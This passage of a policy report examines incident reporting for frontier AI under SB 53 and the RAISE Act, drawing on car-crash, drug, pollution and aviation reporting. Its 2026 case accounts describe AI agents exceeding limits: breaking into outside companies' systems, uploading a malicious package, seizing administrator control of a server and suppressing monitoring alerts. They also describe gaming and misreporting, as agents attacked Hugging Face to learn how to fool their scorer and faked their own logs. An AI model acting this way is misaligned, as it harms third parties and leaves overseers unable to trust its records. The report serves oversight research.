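Anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident to California through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York's new office must create a similar channel. Both acts list the same four items for reports from the public and from developers, including the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

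A victim would struggle with those two. A company that finds an intruder on its server may not know whether it was a person or a model, let alone what the developer was using the model for. The company's report could still be valuable, because Cal OES could compare it with what the developer filed. If the developer had reported nothing, the office would have a reason to ask questions. But SB 53 does not require the office to review the public's reports or reply to the people who send them.

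No member of the public is known to have used the portal, but reports are confidential, so some people may have used it without anyone outside the government knowing. The state's first annual report, due in 2027, will cover incidents reported by the public as well as by companies, as Johnson explained, but only those that Cal OES chose to review.

### The breaches at Google, Anthropic and Meta

In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli startup, was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model. Irregular told the model to obtain information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. In one run, Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In two others, it searched for the company's name, found login details for other businesses in public online repositories, and used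 them to get in.

Google said that Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, after news of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google says it informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but it did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google confirmed the newspaper's report on 18 September (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

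Google explained its silence by saying that the breaches had caused no harm and by comparing them to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison is poor because companies that offer bug bounties invite researchers to look, and these three companies had not. The lack of harm is a better reason and would probably have been enough under SB 53.

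Anthropic had similar breaches and published them sooner. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

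Meta also revealed that its AI had entered outside systems during testing. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the escapes at all four companies, including OpenAI, to misconfigured test environments at Irregular, which worked for each of them.

Irregular notified "all relevant labs" in late July, according to a spokesperson (Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*). Anthropic published within days, while Google kept quiet for about seven weeks. Anthropic had more to explain, since its model's package had run on other people's computers, but the contrast suggests that the timing of public disclosure depended largely on each company's own policy.

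Irregular, the three victims and the federal authorities all knew about the breaches before Google confirmed them, but none had announced them. A breached company may not want its customers to hear about a weak password, and a testing firm depends on developers for its income. SB 53's protections do not cover Irregular's staff, because they do not work for the developer. LawAI criticises the act for not protecting evaluation providers who make reports or help government investigations.

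### Who revealed what

The table lists the best-documented incidents of 2026 in the order in which they occurred, where the date is known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who revealed it first | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | The press (Wall Street Journal) | By 18 September |
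| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | May | The press (Reuters) | September |
| OpenAI's agents hack RubyGems, a service for sharing software | May | OpenAI | By late September |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare website | June | OpenAI, in an email to the Australian government | 10 September |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | July | The victim | 16 July |
| Meta's AI enters outside systems | By mid-September | Meta | By mid-September |
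| OpenAI's internal agents suppress monitoring alerts | Not public | OpenAI | Early October |

Developers were the first to report five of the eight cases, the press two and a victim one. Governments were first in none, although California later used subpoenas to obtain OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control. The table lists no employees, but a reporter's source may have been one.

Five out of eight makes the developers' record look better than it is. Every developer disclosure in the table came after Hugging Face's announcement, as did Irregular's notice to its clients. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, some of the other incidents might still be unknown.

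Eight cases are also too few to measure how candid developers are. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of incidents that developers reveal first could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. But they are not a random sample, because an incident appears in the table only if somebody revealed it. If there had been 100 incidents, and developers had revealed five and outsiders three, the table would look the same as if there had been only eight. There were certainly more than eight. The governor's announcement in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent escapes.

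Even a few cases can show that developers sometimes withhold incidents. Google knew about its breaches, decided not to publish them, and confirmed them only when a newspaper asked, so a developer's public silence is not good evidence that its models have caused no incidents. The press also broke the news of the German hijacking, but neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law expressly protects an employee who takes such a story to a reporter.

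Employees who speak publicly may therefore feel they have to leave first. CalMatters reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up money makes it more likely that he was sincere, but his warning was a forecast about AI in general. A regulator could do more with a dated log or a record of a failed test, but a departing employee who makes either public risks a lawsuit over trade secrets.

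## How compulsory self-reporting has worked in other industries

Companies in older industries have reported on themselves long enough for researchers to check some of the reports against evidence the companies did not control. The closest parallel to frontier AI is the car industry. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies that make or operate self-driving cars or the more advanced driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes. Like AI developers, these companies hold the recordings of what their software did, and their engineers usually understand the software better than any official does.

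### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Under the rules at the time, Cruise had to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's form required a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that later closed the case, neither report mentioned the dragging.

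Before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October 2023, more than 100 of its employees knew that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate (Cruise, 2024). Some of those employees gave the briefings.

| Date in 2023 | What officials learned |
| --- | --- |
| 3 October | In a call with NHTSA, Cruise tries to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging does not play. It later sends NHTSA the full video, then files a report that leaves the dragging out. |
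| 3 October | Cruise tells the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, only that the car stopped on impact and contacted remote assistance. |
| 11 October | Cruise files its second report to NHTSA, again without the dragging. The commission learns that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is trying to get a longer video. |
| 19 October | The commission receives the full video. |
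| 24 October | The Department of Motor Vehicles suspends Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise says publicly that it "proactively shared information" with regulators. |
| 3 November | Cruise corrects its report to NHTSA. |

The omission was discovered because several agencies were dealing with the same crash and shared information. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), officials counted 15 days on which Cruise had not given them a full account, and called its claim of openness misleading.

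Cruise paid the commission $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted to a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors will drop the charge if Cruise keeps to a three-year agreement.

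These payments add up to a little over $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. The suspension hurt Cruise more, because it ended the company's driverless service in California the same day. Cruise replaced its senior managers and laid off staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was possible because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas a frontier AI developer needs no permit in California or New York. The nearest equivalent in the three laws is the European Commission's power to require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

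Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging. It said employees had planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", and were "fixated" on correcting news reports that their car had caused the original collision. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but none of the regulators. Cruise's later admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion, since the charge required an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company preoccupied with clearing its name could easily write a report that contained only true statements but left out the worst fact.

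NHTSA's form made that omission easy to prove because it required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash. SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of an incident. Under that rule, Cruise could have written that its car had braked hard and struck a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path. An official would then have had to argue that the statement was misleading, and answer the defence that Cruise had made it reasonably and in good faith.

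NHTSA also had the full 45-second video on the day it received the false report, and anyone who watched it could see what the report left out. An AI agent's logs can run to thousands of pages, and an official might need the developer's help to interpret them.

After NHTSA stopped trusting Cruise's summaries, the settlement required the company to report every 90 days, for at least two years, how many miles its cars had driven in each postcode, what it had changed in their software and which traffic laws they had broken. Cruise also had to report the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its service, with the threshold for each, and to agree with NHTSA on which measures it would report. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and doesn't require them to be numerical. The scandal also led Cruise to review its earlier crash reports and add missing details to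 four that nobody had questioned.

### Tesla's late reports

In the other major case, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in August 2025 after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them (NHTSA, 2025). It had sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

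The following month NHTSA sent Tesla a list of about 120 suspect reports. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it asked when Tesla had first heard of each crash and what its employees had done to discover it. It also said it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have passed on. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, so Tesla's explanation has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

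The crash-reporting order allows larger penalties than California's SB 53. A company that violates the order can owe up to $27,874 per day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that filed a single report 100 days late could owe nearly $2.8 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day of delay does not count as a new violation.

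NHTSA could begin this audit because Tesla had to give the month of each crash and NHTSA recorded when each report arrived. An official could therefore spot a long delay without knowing anything about the software. California's incident reports must also include the date of the incident, so Cal OES can make the same check, though a company can still say that it discovered the incident late.

NHTSA makes it harder for companies to delay a report by saying that they are still verifying the facts. It defines "notice" of a crash as information from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". Under that definition, OpenAI could not have excused its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach by saying that it was still validating the facts. New York's "reasonable belief" standard comes close to this rule, but California's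 "discovering" standard does not.

### What the crash data cannot show

Even accurate crash reports are hard to compare. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential. They do not have to say how many cars they have or how far the cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. AI incident reports will have the same defect unless a regulator also collects some measure of use, such as the hours that agents worked unsupervised.

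In a June letter, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that a car company could satisfy NHTSA's order and still mislead the public (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, they accused Tesla of comparing crashes that set off its own cars' airbags with a federal count of crashes that required towing a car, a broader category that includes many milder ones. Tesla also counts a crash against its software only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds. The letter is advocacy, and its claim that only Tesla routinely redacts crash details comes from one of the company's critics. But the definitions plainly set different time limits, and readers could notice this because NHTSA had fixed a definition for everyone. No regulator has done that for AI, so two developers can report on "loss of control"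 and mean different things.

NHTSA has cut back its crash-reporting order. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the worst crashes and up to several weeks for minor ones, and they no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. That last change saves paperwork, but a company that files nothing may not have looked for crashes, whereas one that had to certify each month that it had none could be punished for a false statement. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that the whole scheme now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The agency also declined to add near-misses, because reporting them would take more work.

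NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" that helps it decide which crashes to investigate, and has used the reports to open many investigations. This is a fair defence of collecting unverified reports, provided that the agency has investigators. NHTSA has investigators and can order a recall, whereas Cal OES has two budgeted positions for SB 53 and cannot order recalls.

### Drug side effects

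In the United States, a drug manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. California also sets a 15-day deadline for AI developers, but the drug rule is much older. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. About 10% missed the deadline, and companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died.

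Companies may need longer to investigate a death, so lateness does not prove concealment. Still, it is discouraging that the most important reports were the slowest. The researchers calculated the 90% on-time rate by comparing the date a company said it had received the information with the date the FDA received the report, so they could not count reports that companies never sent.

Most drug side effects are never reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports reaching official or company systems with a fuller count, such as one from a close review of patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. Reporting was somewhat better for particular serious reactions to particular drugs, where the median was 85%.

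Those figures mainly reflect underreporting by doctors, who are busy and in many countries have no legal duty to report, so the figures don't show how often companies hide what they know. A manufacturer can report only the reactions it hears about. AI developers may face the same problem, because a person harmed by a chatbot may be no more likely than a patient to write to the company. The EU Code's requirement to search news reports and incident databases addresses this weakness, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

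Under-reporting also makes trends ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 people suffer a reaction to a drug and 60 cases are reported. If 90 cases are reported the following year, either the drug has become 50% more dangerous or the reporting rate has risen from 6% to 9%. Regulators find out which by studying prescription records and making controlled comparisons. If Cal OES's second annual count of AI incidents rises from four to six, the increase will be just as ambiguous, and the office will have no comparable sources to consult.

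### The results of clinical trials

Researchers can see which sponsors have failed to report the results of a clinical trial, because sponsors must list their trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many trials to post results there, usually within a year of finishing. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The government can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

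DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new rule. They found that 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The rate had not improved since mid-2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

The law had probably improved reporting, though. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that only 13% of an earlier group of 13,327 trials met the deadline. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the earlier researchers had to guess which trials the law covered. Within the later group, drug and device companies did much better than universities and hospitals, which weakens the assumption that companies with a commercial interest always withhold results. Large companies have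 departments for this sort of filing. The companies that SB 53 covers are also rich and employ compliance lawyers.

The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the clinical trial reporting law. California will probably have a similar problem if nobody enforces SB 53's routine duties. Outsiders could notice a missing transparency report because model releases are public. But they don't know how many models a company uses internally, so a missing summary of internal-use risk would be hard to notice, like a trial that the sponsor never registered.

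### Pollution that monitors can measure

Since the late 1980s, thousands of American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. The law does not require them to measure their releases, and many estimate them instead. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, with Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air monitor readings for some of the same chemicals. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show falls of similar size.

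The researchers also examined the first digits of the figures. In many naturally varying sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitors' readings followed that kind of pattern. The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not, so the researchers suspected that plants were misreporting them.

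Neither test proves that a particular factory lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and a factory that rounds its estimates will upset the pattern of digits without meaning to deceive. But a study with better instruments also suggests misreporting. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the sulphur dioxide readings that Chinese power plants sent to the government with satellite measurements. The two sources agreed reasonably well where the new limits were less strict, but where the limits were strictest, the plants reported steep falls that the satellites did not show.

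So the reports were least reliable where accurate reporting would have been most expensive. If the same holds for AI, readers should trust a developer's routine results more than its finding that a model falls just short of the threshold that would delay its release. They cannot check this as Karplus and colleagues did, because AI has no equivalent of satellite measurements. Outsiders can query a released model, but its safeguards will hide some of the abilities that a risk assessment covers, and they cannot query an unreleased model.

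### Banks that report too much

Banks file many more reports than the police and prosecutors follow up. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that the police or prosecutors had followed up a median of about 4% of their reports.

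This figure helps the banks argue for lighter duties, but it understates the value of the reports. Investigators also search old reports for names, and a bank may never hear that one of its reports proved useful. Yet the number of reports is a poor guide to whether banks report the cases that matter. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving some $18 trillion in transactions outside its automatic monitoring over six years. Its employees knew that customers were laundering drug money through its branches. A system can therefore receive millions of needless reports and still miss a flagrant case, because banks decide what to monitor and report what that monitoring flags.

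Takáts's model predicts such a flood of reports when banks are fined only for failing to report. The study of Italian banks by Gara, Manaresi and colleagues suggests that inspectors who ask how a bank decides what to report can work better than those one-sided fines. If California combined the much wider definition that Newsom's panel recommended with much larger fines, it would move toward the same problem of too many reports, and it would need staff able to question developers about their monitoring.

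### Risk warnings in annual reports

In 2005, American securities regulators began requiring most listed companies to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports. Critics of compulsory risk disclosure expect companies to list every conceivable danger in language their lawyers have made safe, and the rule let researchers test this. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, measured how much each company wrote about each kind of risk and compared it with other signs of the company's risk, such as its debts and the volatility of its share price.

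Companies facing greater risk wrote longer risk sections, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they actually faced. After a company disclosed more risk than expected, its shares behaved like those of a riskier company, and investors valued it less. Most companies would have preferred to sound safe, so this is some of the best evidence that a mandate can get real information from a party with a reason to withhold it, even when nobody verifies each statement.

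*Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors reacted less to the risk warnings public companies must publish after the 2008 financial crisis, which fits critics' fear that companies pad them to avoid lawsuits. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found stronger reactions when a company named particular people, places and amounts. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) showed that companies mostly repeat last year's text. Those that made substantial changes, especially to the risk section, tended to have poor returns in the following months, evidently because investors had not compared the two versions.

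That last finding applies directly to AI. Readers may learn almost nothing from a single framework full of "appropriate" safeguards, but much more by comparing it with last year's. SB 53 makes the comparison possible by requiring a company to publish any material change, though somebody still has to compare the texts, as Anthropic's rewritten policy showed.

Campbell and colleagues could test the warnings in annual reports against thousands of companies' daily share prices, but frontier AI has no comparable test. Investors have a reason to read risk factors carefully because they lose money when they misread them, whereas almost nobody loses money by misreading a developer's account of biological risk, at least until a disaster happens.

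### Rewards for owning up

Since 1995, the EPA has encouraged companies to report their own violations. If a factory finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency will normally waive the punitive part of the fine, though it can still recover what the factory saved by breaking the law. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared factories that had used this policy with similar ones that had not. Those that reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. The EPA inspected them less often afterwards, and Toffel and Short thought this trust was justified.

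Factories choose whether to report their own violations, so some of the difference between those that do and those that don't may come from the sort of managers they have. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, found no lasting improvement among Michigan factories that had audited themselves. Self-auditing is not the same as reporting violations to the government, so self-reporting could be linked to improvement even if self-auditing is not.

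In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Toffel and Short showed that factories were more likely to disclose violations voluntarily if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this, because leniency is worth little to a factory that does not expect its violations to be found.

Pilots have the best-known reporting system of this kind, created in response to an accident in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

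The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and has collected more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it, removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA has no power to punish pilots. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the violation within ten days, it was inadvertent, and they have had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

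These reports are voluntary, so they are better evidence of what immunity can add to a legal duty to report than of what the duty itself achieves. They are also a poor basis for counting incidents. NASA cautions that they do not represent everything that happens, since people with something to gain from immunity have more reason to write. They are valuable because they describe mistakes that did no harm and would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

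Even a large number of near-miss reports is useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Accident investigators found that pilots had long been reporting close encounters with helicopters there. Flight records already available to the FAA showed 85 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA restricted the helicopter route after the crash.

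OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, most of which appear to have harmed nobody, are the sort of near-miss that pilots report to NASA. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found similar escapes within months of one another, but they have no equivalent body to tell. Under SB 53, companies report to the state, which may sue them, and the law promises no leniency for prompt filing. Immunity would be harder to justify for a company than for a pilot, because a pilot who makes a mistake risks their own life as well as the passengers', whereas a developer might treat immunity as permission to go on testing carelessly. Immunity limited to the fine for an incident that the company reports within days and then corrects would carry less of that risk.

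### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence the reporter does not control | Cruise's crash, air pollution | Only when a model reaches somebody outside the company |
| Frequent, comparable events | Annual reports, car crashes | Few known incidents, with no agreed categories |
| A public list of who owes a report | Clinical trials | Yes for released models, no for internal ones |
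| Inspection | Italian banks, American factories | EU only, since August 2026 |
| Leniency for prompt reports | Pilots, American factories | None in SB 53 |

The evidence behind this table is mostly observational. Apart from some experiments on auditors, nobody has randomly assigned companies to different reporting rules, and the industries differ in ways that could explain the results. Leniency, for instance, may work for factories only because they fear inspection. That would make it a poor first step in California, where the state has no routine power to inspect a developer.

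The most serious gap is the lack of frequent, comparable events, which no law can create. If a developer reports only half of its incidents and outsiders independently discover three, there is a 12.5% chance that the developer will have reported all three and will look perfectly honest. With 20 incidents, the chance is about one in a million. Researchers could detect late drug reports because they had 1.6 million reports to examine, whereas the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 number eight.

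Claims about catastrophic risk are even harder to test. Suppose each of five developers reports a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and ten years pass without one. The chance of that outcome was 95% if the reports were accurate and 60% if every developer had understated the risk tenfold. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the accurate reports by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which would do little to persuade a sceptical reader.

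Smaller incidents happen more often. The companies' own disclosures suggest dozens of cases a year in which a model breaks into someone else's computer system, and each case, like a car crash, has a date and usually a victim. If every developer had to report these break-ins on the same form, along with the number of hours its agents had run, officials could begin to compare companies with one another and check their reports against what victims found on their own servers. This would test whether developers report break-ins honestly, but their estimates of the chance that a model could help someone make a weapon would remain as hard to check as before.

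## What an independent check adds, and which laws require one

Cruise's regulators had a video of the crash, and researchers could compare factories' reports with data from air monitors and satellites. But the evidence about a frontier model usually stays inside the company that built it. A full independent check needs someone who can see that evidence and whom the developer does not control. Most of the checks in current laws are weaker than that.

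### Four degrees of checking

The weakest check is a developer's own statement that outsiders took part. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require nothing stronger, and a large developer can comply with both by stating that no outsiders took part.

A developer can also hire an outside evaluator to test a model. However good the evaluator is, the developer picks it, usually pays it, and decides what it may see and publish. In a statutory audit, the developer still hires the auditor, but the law sets what the auditor must examine and what the public gets to read. A regulator with its own access can examine the model without the developer's invitation.

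| Kind of check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Where a law or code provides for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement about outsiders' involvement | Developer, if it uses anyone | Developer | SB 53; RAISE Act |
| Outside evaluator | Developer | Usually the developer | EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter |
| Auditor under statutory rules | Developer, within limits | Developer | Illinois, from 2028 |
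| Regulator with its own access | European Commission | Public funds | EU AI Act, since August 2026 |

### Two reports on one attack

Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face appeared on 26 August 2026, giving a rare chance to see what outsiders add to a developer's own account. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, produced a 91-page report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

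Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything from their report that was not already public.

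The two reports agree on the main events. Both date the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July and blame it mainly on an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully independent reports would give, because OpenAI drew on Wijk and colleagues' findings for its own report and both teams worked from OpenAI's records.

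The outsiders added most about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions and other material useful for their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate, but had no way to pass them off as honestly earned. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

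If the agents had been looking for an answer key, hiding the key better might have been enough to prevent a repeat. But agents trying to fool the scorer have a reason to falsify records that their overseers also use. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent faked part of its own log so that it showed one command while the agent ran another. These were small tests of the technique. Wherever the agents explained their tampering, they were trying to trick the scorer, not people. OpenAI could cite this if anyone argued that the agents had deceived the company in the sense of SB 53.

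The outsiders could not see how OpenAI had missed the warnings, which OpenAI described itself. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server that supplied their software. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the attack began.

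These are the most embarrassing facts in either report, and a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own negligence. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the list was complete. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat, and they could not examine anything from before 26 June or after 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control emerged only later.

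Wijk and colleagues tested whether OpenAI had given them enough material. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had touched the main message board. To look for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor could use the same method on any developer that keeps two sets of records that should match.

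Here both sets still came from OpenAI. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had done so but could not rule it out.

The investigators also could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Although the investigators were independent of OpenAI, their main tool was an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Sol missed a large amount of data in one early analysis, and nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

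OpenAI could redact the report, which raises the problem of omissions again. To address this, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can't see what is missing, but they know METR did not think it changed the result. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty.

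Wijk and colleagues also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Most evaluators would have the same worry, but few would disclose it. The admission shows that evaluators can feel pressure even without taking a fee, because developers also decide whom to invite next.

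### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how fees affect auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

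They let 240 factories keep choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore missed at least 88% of the violators, and many of their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. The factories responded by polluting less, and the worst offenders accounted for most of the reduction.

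Those figures show how much an auditor's signature could add to a developer's reassurance. In the earlier example, an unchecked reassurance lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 8.6%. Suppose an auditor signs 95% of the true reassurances. If the auditor also signs 88% of the false ones, like the auditors Gujarat's factories had chosen, a signed reassurance lowers the chance only to 8.0%. If the auditor signs 80% fewer of the false ones, the chance falls to 1.7%.

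The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay and how much from random assignment or repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to audit than AI. An engineer can measure it with a probe in the chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no law sets a limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon. Gujarat also had many auditors to draw from. If only three organisations were competent to audit frontier models, random assignment would give each developer a one-in-three chance of getting the auditor it would have picked anyway.

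### The audits that California and New York dropped

SB 53 does not require independent audits, but an earlier version would have. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, described any substantial lapses, and sent the attorney general a summary that fairly presented the outcome within 30 days of finishing.

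Legislators had already removed this requirement when they narrowed whistleblower protections in early September 2025. New York's RAISE Act also began as a bill requiring a yearly independent audit, but the final version does not require one.

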